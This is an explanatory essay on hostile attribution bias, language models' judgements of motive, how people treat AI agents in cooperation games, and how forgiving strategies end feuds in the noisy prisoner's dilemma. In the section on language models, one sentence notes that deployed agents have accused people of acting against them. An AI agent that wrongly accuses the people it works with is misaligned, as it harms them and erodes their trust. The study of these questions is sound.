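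Caution can also look like bias. A shopkeeper may think that a missing signature on a delivery note is probably an oversight and still refuse the goods, because the harm he would suffer if he were wrong lowers his threshold for acting. To separate caution from bias, an experimenter can ask people how probable hostile intent is, ask separately what they would do, and then increase the harm that would follow from ignoring a real attack. A cautious person will retaliate more readily but should give the same probability. If his estimate rises with the stakes, his judgement of intent is biased as well. In the study by Dodge and colleagues, children chose a peaceful response four times out of five even after judging an act hostile, so their actions were largely separate from their beliefs about intent.

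People also tend to explain what others do by their character and to overlook their circumstances. They can do this without suspecting hostility, for example when someone blames a late delivery on the driver's laziness rather than on traffic. The same tendency should appear with good deeds, as when a waiter credits a customer's generosity for a tip that the restaurant added automatically. Hostile attribution bias, by contrast, should appear only when something bad has happened, and as a belief about intent. Combs and colleagues found some evidence that the two are separate. Their questionnaire helped predict paranoia even after they controlled for people's tendency to blame others rather than circumstances.

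People might also see hostility because they are bad at reading intentions. If so, the bias should shrink as that skill improves. *Was it meant to be mean?* (2018) found that young children who understood that others can hold false beliefs made more use of information about intent, but were no less biased. The more biased children relied more on the outcome than other children did. They seem to have been especially sensitive to harm, so making the damage worse without changing the evidence of intent should shift their judgements more than other children's.

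### The sinister attribution error

In organisations, people who aren't generally suspicious may become so because of their position. In *The Sinister Attribution Error*, Kramer (1994) used the title phrase to mean reading too much personal malice into what colleagues do. Suppose a colleague passes you in the hallway without saying hello. She may be angry about something you did, or she may be thinking about a traffic ticket. Kramer argued that people who feel watched or judged are too quick to choose the personal explanation. Email seems to invite the same mistake, and Kramer says many people have experienced it there (quoted in Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2014).

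Kramer gave 204 business students eight stories in which a fellow student did something that might have violated their trust. The students rated how likely a personal and an impersonal explanation were, each from 1 to 7. First-year students rated the personal explanation at 3.92 when the other student was in the second year and at 3.33 when he was also in the first. Second-year students rated it at about 3.4 in both cases. First-year students still found the impersonal explanation more likely, at 4.41, so they were less charitable than second-year students but not convinced that anyone was against them.

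These ratings don't prove the newcomers were wrong, since second-year students may really have treated them worse. Kramer's second experiment avoids this problem. He had 56 students sit at joysticks, separated by partitions, and watch a dot of light on a dark screen. He told them that each of six players would earn one cent a second while the dot stayed in the centre. If it entered one player's sector, that player would earn 1.5 cents a second and the others half a cent. He also told them that the computer sometimes made the dot drift, so they had an innocent explanation for any movement.

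In reality the joysticks did nothing and the dot never moved. The players' own eye movements made it seem to drift, so anyone who thought another player had moved it was mistaken. Kramer randomly assigned players to conditions that varied how self-conscious they were and how much they dwelt on the others' motives. He reports that the results replicated and extended those of the first experiment.

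A sinister attribution error should depend on the situation, while a hostile attribution bias should persist in the same person across situations. To tell them apart, a researcher could test the same people as newcomers and again once they had settled in. Kramer's first study doesn't do this, because his first-year and second-year students were different people. The dot experiment is better evidence that the situation matters, because it used random assignment.

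Such suspicion may also be useful, and in *Organizational Paranoia* Kramer considers what function it might serve in an organisation. An employee whose rivals really are working against him may do well to check his suspicions, even if most turn out to be false. Checking would be caution rather than error, provided he remembers how often he has been wrong.

### Language models judging people

The evidence so far suggests that language models are less suspicious than people in at least one kind of case, even though they learn from text that people wrote and so might have picked up people's suspicions.

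*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) uses a story about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services he never provided. In different versions, the doctor keeps quiet or reports the colleague to the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a national newspaper. The reader then rates 12 statements about the doctor's motives from 1 to 6. Three statements are about duty, three about concern for others, three about self-interest and three about a wish to harm or humiliate others.

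Wu and Shi compared the ratings of ten models with those of 867 people in two groups. When the doctor reported the fraud, every model rated the wish to harm lower than people did. For Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, the gap was between 0.47 and 0.97 points across the four versions. Across the reporting versions, it was between 0.08 and 1.71 points for four recent Claude models, and between 0.69 and 2.35 for five other models the researchers had tested earlier. But Gemma also rated a doctor who kept quiet lower than people did on all four motives, including the good ones.

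The difference was starker when nobody suggested any motives. In a similar story, an insurance employee learns that colleagues have misled customers. Depending on the version, 8.5% to 16.3% of people's answers mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues, compared with at most 1% of Gemma's. Gemma's share rose to between 55% and 93% when Wu and Shi added a sentence that gave the employee a grudge, but was 7% or less when the added sentence was about moving an armchair.

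Gemma can therefore attribute malice, but it seems to do so only when the text gives a reason. For an agent that keeps notes, this sensitivity may matter more than the model's usual charity, because a note about an old quarrel could lead the agent to see hostility in an accident it would otherwise have read as benign. No people read the version of the story with the grudge, so it is hard to say whether the model's reaction was excessive.

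A model might also suspect malice but not report it, because its training discouraged accusations. Wu and Shi looked for this in Gemma using linear probes, simple statistical tools that read a property from a model's internal activity. They trained a probe for each motive on 70 everyday events, each written in four versions that differed only in why the person acted. They then compared the probe's reading just before the model answered with the model's own rating.

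Wu and Shi found no significant difference between Gemma's ratings and its internal readings for self-interest and the wish to harm, so there was no sign that the model was concealing suspicion. Its ratings of the doctor's sense of duty and concern for others were clearly higher than the internal readings. When Wu and Shi pushed the internal activity towards malice, the ratings of both bad motives rose to about the human level. However, a linear probe can miss nonlinear patterns, and the researchers probed only one of the ten models.

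These results suggest that the model is too trusting rather than too suspicious, but only by comparison with people. The doctor is fictional and has no true motive, so people may instead be too cynical about whistleblowers. The case also differs from misattributed hostility, which typically involves an act that may not have been deliberate and a judge who was harmed by it. The doctor acted on purpose, and the model judged him as a bystander. A model that is charitable toward strangers in a story may judge differently when somebody seems to be obstructing its own task, and deployed agents have accused people of acting against them.

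Other work on language models and attribution addresses different questions. *Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics* (2026) reports that three open models, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, showed biases in attributing behaviour to personal or situational causes when they classified social-media messages. Adding information about a message's context and goal to the prompt reduced these biases. A model could show such biases without seeing any hostility in a message.

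Lyu, Combs and colleagues (2025), in *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire*, trained two models to score people's written answers to the AIHQ, and the models' scores agreed well with those of human raters. Recognizing a hostile attribution in someone else's answer does not mean that a model would make one itself. The questionnaire's stories are ambiguous, so a model's own answers to them could not be marked right or wrong. A better test would show the model records of a noisy game in which the intended moves are known, and count both the accidents it calls deliberate and the deliberate defections it calls accidental.

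### People judging machines

People who distrust machines might see hostility in an AI agent's behaviour. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, tested whether people at least expect AI agents to be selfish. Participants played a game once with either a person or an AI agent that made choices as people do. They also predicted the other player's choice.

In the trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or trust the second player. The second player then either shares, so that both get 70, or takes 100 and leaves the first player nothing. The experiments also included the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt. In both the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, but in chicken mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. In the stag hunt, a player who expects cooperation does best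 to cooperate too.

| Game | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (second player) | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

People expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a person, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The prisoner's dilemma had only about 100 participants in each group, so a real difference of several points could have gone undetected. People nevertheless cooperated significantly less with the AI in the three games where exploiting a cooperator pays. In the stag hunt, where it doesn't pay, the difference was small and could have been due to chance. This pattern would result from a greater willingness to take advantage of a machine,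 not from fear of being attacked. Participants also felt guilty about exploiting people but not the AI.

An AI agent therefore has reason to interpret a person's defection differently than another person would. Suppose noise reversed one move in ten in the trust game. Since 75% of second players returned a person's trust, a person whose trust went unreturned could put the chance of an accident at 25%. Only 34% returned an AI's trust, so an AI in the same position could put the chance at about 5%. An agent that expected people to treat it as they treat one another would excuse too many defections as accidents. But most of the players who didn't return the AI's trust probably just wanted the extra points, so the agent would also be wrong to conclude that they wanted to harm it.

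How much cooperation an agent should expect from people also depends on where they come from. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) found that participants in the United States cooperated significantly less with artificial agents than with people, while participants in Japan cooperated equally with both. An agent that had learned from American players would be too suspicious of Japanese players.

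In repeated games, suspicion could play a larger part. According to Karpus and colleagues, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) found that cooperation with an algorithm collapsed once people knew it was a machine. People may have interpreted the machine's defections less charitably, but they may equally have wanted to exploit it or cared less about what it thought of them. We can't tell which from the fall in cooperation alone.

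Predicting what an AI agent will do also differs from judging what it meant by a past action. The one-shot games contained no accidental defections for people to misread, and they ended before anyone could punish the other player. To measure misattributed hostility directly, an experimenter could pair some participants with a person and others with an AI agent that plays the same way, add noise at a known rate, and ask participants after each defection by their partner whether it was intended. The software would record every intended move, so the experimenter could count how many accidents each group mistook for attacks. If players could also pay to reduce their partner's score, the experiment would show whether people punish an AI agent more than a person for the same accident.

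## How one mistake starts a run of retaliation, and how much generosity ends it

A player who uses tit-for-tat answers an accidental defection exactly as he would a deliberate one, as if every harmful act were hostile. Two such players cooperate in every round when there is no noise, but even a little noise eventually leads them to spend three-quarters of their rounds in feuds that neither wanted.

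### Two tit-for-tat players after one accident

Suppose Ann and Bob both use tit-for-tat, and noise turns Ann's cooperation in round 2 into a defection that both of them see.

| Round | Ann | Bob | Points (Ann, Bob) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 2 | defects by accident | cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 |
| 4 | defects | cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 5 | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 |

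In round 3, Ann copies Bob's cooperation and Bob copies Ann's defection. From round 4 on, they swap roles every round. Each now averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Neither makes a mistake after round 2, since every later move follows tit-for-tat.

Only another error can change the pattern. In round 6, Ann is due to defect and Bob to cooperate. If noise turns Ann's defection into cooperation, both cooperate and the retaliation ends. If noise turns Bob's cooperation into defection, both defect, and they keep defecting for 1 point each until another error occurs. That error only returns them to alternating retaliation, so they need two errors to get from mutual defection to cooperation.

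To find how often each outcome occurs in the long run, we can ignore the rare rounds in which both players err. An error by either player turns mutual cooperation or mutual defection into alternation. Errors end alternation at the same rate, but half of them lead to mutual cooperation and half to mutual defection. These shifts balance only if alternation takes up half of all rounds, and mutual cooperation and mutual defection a quarter each. Ann is the lone defector in half of the alternating rounds and Bob in the other half, so all four joint outcomes are equally frequent.

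Each player therefore cooperates only 50% of the time and averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997) give the general formula, (R + S + T + P)/4, in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*. According to Discover's *Forgiveness Math*, Karl Sigmund called this a terrible performance, since players who chose at random would do just as well.

The error rate ε doesn't appear in the result. It affects only how quickly cooperation decays. The probability that a tit-for-tat player cooperates in round n is

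½ [1 + (1 − 2ε)ⁿ]

With an error rate (ε) of 0.10, cooperation between tit-for-tat players falls to 55% by round 10. With ε at 0.01, it is still 68% in round 50 and 57% in round 100. At the lower rate, an error interrupts mutual cooperation about once every 50 rounds, and the players then take about 150 rounds on average to restore it. Making errors ten times rarer would lengthen the periods of cooperation, but also the periods of retaliation, because the errors that end retaliation would be rarer too. This is why tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise, as Molander (1985) showed in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*.

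The feud is worse when players take turns, as people do when they exchange messages. In *Optimality Under Noise*, Neill (2001) scores each move together with the other player's previous one. If Ann defects by accident, Bob defects in response, then Ann does the same, and they are immediately in mutual defection. One more error is enough to end it. When errors are rare, the players spend about half their time in mutual cooperation and half in mutual defection, so they average 2 points rather than 2.25.

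A player who never forgives does worse still. Boerlijst and colleagues describe a rule called GRIM, which cooperates only if both players cooperated in the previous round. If two GRIM players meet, the first accident ends their cooperation, and they resume it only if both later cooperate by accident in the same round. With ε at 0.01, that takes 10,000 rounds on average. In *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016) call such a rule a self-defector because its rate of cooperation with itself approaches zero as errors become rarer. The threat of permanent retaliation deters deliberate defectors very well, but between two well-meaning players an accident eventually triggers that retaliation.

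### Generous tit-for-tat

Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and cooperates with a fixed probability g after the other player defects. Strict tit-for-tat is the case where g is 0.

Suppose Ann and Bob both use generous tit-for-tat, each letting a defection pass with probability g = 1/3, and Ann defects by accident. Bob cooperates anyway with probability 1/3 and retaliates with probability 2/3. If he retaliates, Ann faces the same choice with the same odds. The run of retaliation ends the first time either of them lets a defection pass, so the expected number of retaliations is (1 − g)/g, which is 2 here. Long runs can still happen, but the chance of five or more retaliations in a row is only 13%.

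In each round of the feud, the two players together get 5 points instead of 6. Counting the round with the accident, they lose 1/g points per error on average, or 3 points when g is 1/3. With strict tit-for-tat and ε at 0.01, they lose about 300 points per error, because the feud lasts much longer and includes spells of mutual defection.

The table gives the long-run average payoff per round when both players use the same rule.

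| Rule | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| GRIM | 1.04 | 1.37 |
| Strict tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, g = 1/3 | 2.97 | 2.74 |
| Always cooperate | 2.99 | 2.89 |

Players who always cooperate do best with each other, but anyone who defects against them gets 5 points in nearly every round. Generous tit-for-tat recovers most of the points that strict tit-for-tat loses to noise, and it still punishes two defections in three.

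Generous tit-for-tat also works without any judgement about intent. Unlike the Bayesian observers described earlier, a player using it treats accidents and attacks the same way. The player retaliates with a probability high enough to make deliberate defection unprofitable, but low enough to let a feud die out.

### How much generosity is safe

If g is too high, a partner can gain by defecting on purpose. He might do this in two ways, and each puts a limit on g. To keep the algebra simple, we assume for now that the game is very long and errors are too rare to affect the totals.

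The first is to defect occasionally. Suppose your partner has been cooperating and defects once. He gets T instead of R in that round, a gain of T − R. In the next round he goes back to cooperating. You retaliate with probability 1 − g, and if you do, he gets S instead of R. After that you cooperate again, because his last move was cooperation. Defecting once therefore doesn't pay if

T − R ≤ (1 − g)(R − S), which means g ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S)

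In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who defects once against a cooperating partner gets 5 points instead of 3, a gain of 2. If the player cooperates in the next round and the partner retaliates, the player gets 0 instead of 3, a loss of 3. The expected loss at least cancels the gain only if the partner retaliates at least two times in three, so g, the probability of forgiving a defection, can be at most 1/3.

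The other way is to defect all the time. You then forgive him in a fraction g of the rounds, when he gets T, and defect in the rest, when he gets P. His average is gT + (1 − g)P, and he does no better than by cooperating if

gT + (1 − g)P ≤ R, which means g ≤ (R − P)/(T − P)

With the usual payoffs, his average is 1 + 4g, which reaches 3 when g is 1/2.

Both conditions must hold, so the largest safe generosity is the smaller of the two limits:

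g = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}

With the usual payoffs this is 1/3. Discover reports that Molander had already arrived at this figure in the early 1980s.

Akin (2012), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that if neither of these two deviations beats cooperation, no other strategy does, however much of the game's history it uses. The theorem applies to a partner facing any strategy that looks only at the previous round and always continues mutual cooperation, including generous tit-for-tat. Putting generous tit-for-tat's probabilities into Akin's two inequalities gives the two limits above.

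The temptation to defect, T, determines which limit matters. Boerlijst and colleagues ran simulations with T at 3.5 and at 5.5, keeping the other payoffs at 3, 1 and 0. The limits for those two values and for the usual T of 5 are as follows.

| Temptation T | Limit set by occasional defection | Limit set by constant defection | Largest safe g | Expected retaliations after an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
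| 3.5 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2 |
| 5.5 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 5 |

When defection brings only a small gain, you can safely forgive four defections in five. As the gain grows, occasional defection becomes the greater danger, and the share you can safely forgive falls quickly.

Setting g slightly below the limit is wise. At exactly 1/3, a partner who alternates between defecting and cooperating averages 3 points, the same as if he always cooperated, so he has no reason to prefer either. If he alternates, you average only about 2.17. Akin distinguishes strategies that leave a partner nothing to gain by abandoning cooperation from strategies that make him worse off whenever he does. Generous tit-for-tat is in the second group only if g is below both limits. At g = 0.3, the partner loses slightly more from a deliberate defection than he gains, and the expected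 number of retaliations is only slightly higher, at 2.3 compared with 2 at g = 1/3.

Forgiveness must also be unpredictable. If you let every third defection pass, a partner who kept count would know which defections would go unpunished.

The calculation also applies to a hypocrite who hides deliberate defections among the accidents. A generous tit-for-tat player with g below the limit doesn't have to catch him, because each deliberate defection loses the hypocrite more on average than it gains him.

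### Generosity in evolving populations

A generous strategy is safe once everyone uses it, but that doesn't explain how it could become common. Sigmund and Martin Nowak investigated this in a computer simulation published in 1992. They started with 99 strategies, each with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating in response to the other player's last move. Strategies that scored well became more common in the next generation, and those that scored badly died out.

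According to Discover, generous strategies kept winning at first. Nowak then found that his home-made random number generator had produced some strategies, including tit-for-tat, too often. When he corrected it, constant defection took over almost every time. The outcome changed again when he and Sigmund added strict tit-for-tat as about 1% of the population.

With that addition, defectors still did best for roughly the first 100 generations, while they had over-trusting players to exploit, and strict tit-for-tat barely survived. Once the over-trusting players had almost disappeared, the defectors had only each other and the retaliators to play against, and tit-for-tat spread rapidly. By about generation 300, generous tit-for-tat had replaced the strict version.

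The payoffs explain why strict tit-for-tat had to come before generous tit-for-tat. Among defectors, a generous player with g = 1/3 averages 2/3 of a point a round, because he keeps forgiving players who never reciprocate, while defectors get 1 point from each other. He can make up the difference only against other generous players, who with the usual payoffs must be more than a third of the population to do better than defectors. A strict tit-for-tat player loses almost nothing to a defector in a long game and averages 2.25 points a round with others of his kind, so even a small group of them can grow. This is why Boerlijst and colleagues say generous tit-for-tat needs a "catalyser". Once most players reciprocate, forgiveness becomes an advantage, because a generous player quickly returns to cooperating with everyone after an accidental defection, while strict players keep retaliating against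 each other.

Baek and colleagues found that strict tit-for-tat also does not last when players cannot forgive at random. Their players could only always cooperate, always defect, copy the partner's last move or do the opposite of it. Tit-for-tat displaced the defectors, then unconditional cooperators displaced tit-for-tat because unconditional cooperators never feuded, and defectors then exploited them. With 1% noise, and with cooperation reducing a player's own payoff by 60% of what it added to the partner's, the population consisted of defectors about 62% of the time.

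When Baek and colleagues let players cooperate with any probability, generous strategies could sustain cooperation for long periods, but only if players gave up little by cooperating. Under weak selection, where payoffs only slightly influence which strategies spread, evolution favoured a generous strategy only when a cooperating player gave up less than about a quarter of what the other player gained. Widespread cooperation also makes generous populations vulnerable to defectors. When nearly everyone cooperates, a player who would never retaliate does about as well as one who would, so unconditional cooperators can accumulate by chance until there are enough of them for defectors to exploit. Sigmund also did not expect the generous end state of his simulation to last once players could use longer memories and other new strategies.

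*From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) found stronger support for generosity. In its model, a population could adopt any strategy that depends only on the previous round. New strategies were chosen at random, and each either took over the population or vanished. Its chance of taking over depended on its payoffs. A player who cooperated lost 1 point and gave the other player 3.

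In their terms, a generous strategy either gives both players the full reward for mutual cooperation or leaves the generous player with less than his opponent, so it can never win an individual match. Nevertheless, evolution strongly favoured generous strategies in all but very small populations. The population spent more than 100 times as long near one especially stable group of these strategies as it would have by chance.

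The strategies in this group are not very generous. Each enforces a fixed ratio between what the two players lose when cooperation fails. For every point the generous player falls short of the reward for mutual cooperation, the opponent falls short by a fraction χ of a point. A strategy is robust if selection never helps another strategy replace it. In a large population, this requires χ to be more than 1/2, so the opponent must lose more than half as much as the generous player.

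This requirement is much stricter than the one for a game between two players. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, both limits on g equal 2/3. Stewart and Plotkin classify generous tit-for-tat at that maximum as not robust, because χ is then 0 and an opponent loses nothing by defecting. For a player who forgives at a fixed rate, their condition requires g to be above 0 and at most 2/7, or about 0.29, so strict tit-for-tat, where g is 0, isn't robust either. The best amount of forgiveness in a population is therefore well below the most a player could safely offer a single partner.

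Their result doesn't depend on noise, because every move the players choose takes effect. But many of the randomly generated strategies sometimes defect without provocation, which looks the same to a partner as an accident.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

Brembs (1996) reviewed research on the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation* and concluded that changing any of the game's many parameters changes the outcome. The value of 1/3 likewise holds only when the payoffs are known, the game is long, errors are rare and the two players can hurt each other equally.

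In practice people rarely know their partner's payoffs. Suppose you set g at 1/3 because you think the temptation is 5, but for your partner it is 5.5. He then gains 2.5 points from each deliberate defection and loses an average of 2 to your retaliation, so he does better by exploiting you. If the temptation is 3.5, he won't exploit you, but you will retaliate more than you need to.

When choosing g, it is usually better to guess too low than too high. With the usual payoffs, reducing g from 1/3 to 1/5 raises the pair's loss per accident from 3 points to 5. Forgiving sometimes matters much more than the exact rate. With ε at 0.01, two players average 2.25 points with no forgiveness, 2.91 with g at 0.1, and 2.97 with g at 1/3.

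Short games leave less room for generosity, because a partner who defects near the end may never face retaliation. If another round follows with probability w, the expected cost of a single defection shrinks in proportion to w, and the first limit becomes

g ≤ 1 − (T − R)/[w(R − S)]

With the usual payoffs, the largest safe g is 0.26 in a game that lasts ten rounds on average (w = 0.9). In a game that lasts three rounds on average (w = 2/3), it is 0, and even strict tit-for-tat only just sustains cooperation. In games where a cooperator pays a cost to give the other player a benefit, reciprocators can resist defectors only if w exceeds the cost divided by the benefit (Ohtsuki and Nowak, 2007, *Direct reciprocity on graphs*). When w equals that ratio, the largest safe g is again 0. *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games* (2017) shows that generous strategies of the kind Stewart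 and Plotkin studied can exist in such games, but they must cooperate in the first round and after every round of mutual cooperation.

Accidents are also less of a problem in short games. If each move has a 1% chance of error, two players have only an 18% chance of any error in ten rounds, so they lose little by using strict tit-for-tat.

When one side is more powerful, each player has to apply the formula to the other's payoffs, because retaliation must outweigh the other's temptation to defect. Suppose your partner still gains 2 points by defecting, but your retaliation takes away only 2.2 points instead of 3. Your largest safe g is then 0.09. If retaliation takes away less than 2 points, even certain retaliation won't deter an occasional defection. The artillery in the First World War was in roughly the position of this partner, and a large company may be too when a single customer threatens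 to leave. Two players with unequal power should therefore forgive at different rates. The stronger side can forgive more often, because its retaliation hurts the weaker side enough to deter defection even when retaliation is unlikely.

Frequent errors reduce safe generosity as well. Noise may cancel a deliberate defection, and it may cancel the retaliation or produce a defection that would have happened anyway, so a partner's choice has less influence on what you do next. With the usual payoffs, a partner who otherwise always means to cooperate gains nothing from one deliberate defection as long as

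g ≤ 1 − (2 − ε)/[(1 − 2ε)(3 + ε)]

When the noise rate ε is 0.01, a player can safely forgive up to 32% of defections, close to a third. When ε is 0.10, the limit falls to 23%, so forgiving a third is too generous. Above about 22% noise, even strict tit-for-tat fails to deter exploitation. Frequent accidents increase the need for forgiveness but reduce the amount a player can safely give. To forgive more without inviting exploitation, a player has to use more information than the partner's last move, such as whether this was a first defection or who started the feud.

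The formula also assumes that a player's dealings with one partner don't affect how he treats another. In reality, someone cheated by one customer may be short with the next. Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues studied this in *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* (2018) by sometimes replacing a player's response to his current partner with his response to the previous one. They put one constant defector in the middle of a five-by-five grid with 24 players who reciprocated, and made such mix-ups possible in half of all encounters. When the 24 used strict tit-for-tat, defection spread from neighbour to neighbour until nobody cooperated. With generous tit-for-tat (g = 1/3), only the defector's neighbours lost much.

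A player in this position retaliates against people who have done nothing to him, and they can't tell his retaliation from an attack. More partners make the problem worse. In a group of 16 players with one defector, the generous players outscored him at mix-up rates of up to 85% when they were arranged in a circle with two partners each, but only up to 41% when everybody played with everybody. Reiter and colleagues also found that the maximum generosity that could resist a defector fell as mix-ups became more common and as players had more partners. The level of generosity that protected cooperation best first rose with the number of mix-ups and then fell. Some forgiveness keeps defection from spreading while mix-ups are rare, but once they are frequent it spreads anyway, and the players do better to focus on limiting what the defector gains.

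## Leniency, contrition and other ways to absorb a mistake

Generous tit-for-tat responds only to the partner's last move. Rules that use more of the history can often end a feud sooner.

### One accident under three rules

Leniency means not punishing a first defection. Its simplest form is tit-for-two-tats, which cooperates unless the other player defected in both of the last two rounds. Contrite tit-for-tat retaliates like tit-for-tat, but a player who has defected by mistake accepts the punishment without striking back. Win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, repeats its last move if that earned 5 or 3 points and switches if it earned 1 or 0, so it cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round.

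Suppose again that Ann and Bob use the same rule and have been cooperating. In round 2, noise turns Ann's cooperation into a defection that both of them see.

| Round | Tit-for-two-tats | Contrite tit-for-tat | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | only Ann defects | only Ann defects | only Ann defects |
| 3 | both cooperate | only Bob defects | both defect |
| 4 | both cooperate | both cooperate | both cooperate |
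| Points the pair loses | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Tit-for-two-tats recovers in the next round, and the other two rules take one round more. All three do far better than strict tit-for-tat.

The rules also divide the loss differently. Under tit-for-two-tats, Ann keeps the 2 extra points from her accident and Bob is 3 points short. Under win-stay, lose-shift, Ann gets 5 and then 1, the same total as for two rounds of cooperation, while Bob loses 5 points. Under contrite tit-for-tat, Ann in effect compensates Bob by cooperating while he defects, and each of them gets 5 points over the two rounds instead of 6.

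### Standing

To accept punishment only when she deserves it, Ann has to know who started the feud. The economist Robert Sugden proposed in 1986 that each player should have a standing, good or bad, which both players update after every round. Boerlijst and colleagues give the rules:

- A player who cooperates is in good standing.
- A player who defects stays in good standing only if he was provoked, meaning that he was in good standing and the other player was not.
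- Any other defection puts a player in bad standing.

Contrite tit-for-tat begins by cooperating and defects only when provoked. Ann's accident in round 2 puts her in bad standing. In round 3 Bob defects because he was provoked, so he stays in good standing, while Ann cooperates and regains hers. With both in good standing, they cooperate in round 4.

Players can't always work out their standing from the last few moves. In a long feud where Ann and Bob take turns defecting, the recent moves look the same whoever started it. Boerlijst and colleagues point out that no finite memory of moves is enough, because the first defection may have happened before the remembered rounds.

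A contrite player also punishes every deliberate defection, whereas a generous player has to let some go unpunished to end feuds.

### When the two sides disagree about who erred

All this assumes that Ann and Bob agree about each other's standing. Suppose instead that both cooperate in round 2, but Ann wrongly sees Bob defect.

| Round | Ann | Bob | What Ann believes | What Bob believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
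| 2 | cooperates | cooperates | Bob defected without cause | both cooperated |
| 3 | defects | cooperates | she was provoked | Ann defected without cause |
| 4 | cooperates | defects | Bob defected without cause | he was provoked |
| 5 | defects | cooperates | she was provoked | Ann defected without cause |

They go on alternating, like two feuding tit-for-tat players. Both are willing to be contrite, but neither thinks they have done anything wrong. Herrera and Kydd note that in such a conflict between states, neither side apologises because each thinks it is owed an apology.

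A contrite player must also know when her own move has gone wrong, and the programs in Au and Nau's tournament did not have this information. An AI agent that doesn't know its payment failed would take the seller's complaint for an unprovoked attack.

The other two rules don't depend on blame and survive this error. Tit-for-two-tats ignores a single defection, real or imagined. Under win-stay, lose-shift, Ann defects in round 3, both defect in round 4, and both cooperate in round 5. The pair loses 5 points, the same as after an execution error. Both players can see the mutual defection, and both respond to it by cooperating, whoever they think was at fault.

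### How a constant defector exploits win-stay, lose-shift

A player who always defects can exploit this readiness to try again. A win-stay, lose-shift player who cooperates with him gets 0 and switches to defection. She then gets 1, which also counts as a loss, so she switches back to cooperation. She keeps alternating and averages half a point a round. The defector alternates between 5 and 1 and averages 3, the same as he would get from mutual cooperation. Against tit-for-tat, he would average little more than 1 point a round in a long game.

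Occasional defection is also tempting. With the usual payoffs, a player who defects once against a win-stay, lose-shift partner and then follows the same rule gets 5 in the first round and 1 in the second, when both defect. Two rounds of cooperation would have given the same total, so the player comes out ahead if there is any chance that the game will end after the first round. The rule is safer when the temptation payoff, T, is lower. With T at 3.5, a single defection lowers the player's expected score if the chance of another round is above 1/4.

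Boerlijst and colleagues describe a more cautious version of Pavlov, called Prudent Pavlov, which returns to cooperation only after two rounds of mutual defection. It recovers from both execution and perception errors, and with the usual payoffs it is stable if the chance of another round is above about 0.62. But a constant defector still gets 5 points from it every third round, and an accident between two Prudent Pavlov players loses them 9 points in total, compared with 5 for two ordinary Pavlov players.

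Tit-for-two-tats has a different weakness. It never punishes a partner who alternates between defection and cooperation, because he never defects twice in a row. He averages 4 points per round, while the lenient player averages 1.5.

### Recovering with a partner who uses another rule

A rule that recovers quickly from a mistake when it plays against itself may not do so against another forgiving rule. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (Yi, Baek and Choi, 2016) shows that one accidental defection by either player is enough to put tit-for-two-tats and win-stay, lose-shift into a repeating four-round cycle. Tit-for-two-tats lets two defections pass, then defects for two rounds. Win-stay, lose-shift defects in the first of those rounds, cooperates in the second, and returns to defecting because its cooperation was met with defection. With the usual payoffs,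 tit-for-two-tats averages 1.5 points a round and win-stay, lose-shift averages 2.75.

Contrite tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift also do poorly when paired. By Boerlijst and colleagues' formula, each averages about 2.33 points when errors are rare, barely more than two strict tit-for-tat players get.

The best way to cope with noise depends on who else is playing. In *When in Doubt*, Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991) ran a computer tournament of the noisy prisoner's dilemma. Tit-for-tat, which had won Axelrod's tournaments without noise, did rather poorly. The entries that did well were generous, in the broad sense that they cooperated more than their partners did.

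Wu and Axelrod used tournaments, simulated evolution and theory to compare win-stay, lose-shift with generous and contrite versions of tit-for-tat. The generous version was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise. If they had adapted, the contrite version was even better, because it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation. Wu and Axelrod concluded that win-stay, lose-shift was not robust.

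Pairing each strategy with a strict tit-for-tat player, who makes no allowance for noise, shows how generosity and contrition differ. Suppose Ann is contrite and Bob uses strict tit-for-tat. If Ann defects by accident, she accepts Bob's retaliation and the feud ends. But if Bob defects by accident, Ann retaliates, Bob copies her defection, and Ann takes this as a new provocation, so her contrition repairs only her own mistakes. If Ann were generous instead, she could end the feud by letting one of Bob's defections pass, whichever of them had started it. If Bob is contrite too, each repairs their own mistakes and generosity is no longer needed.

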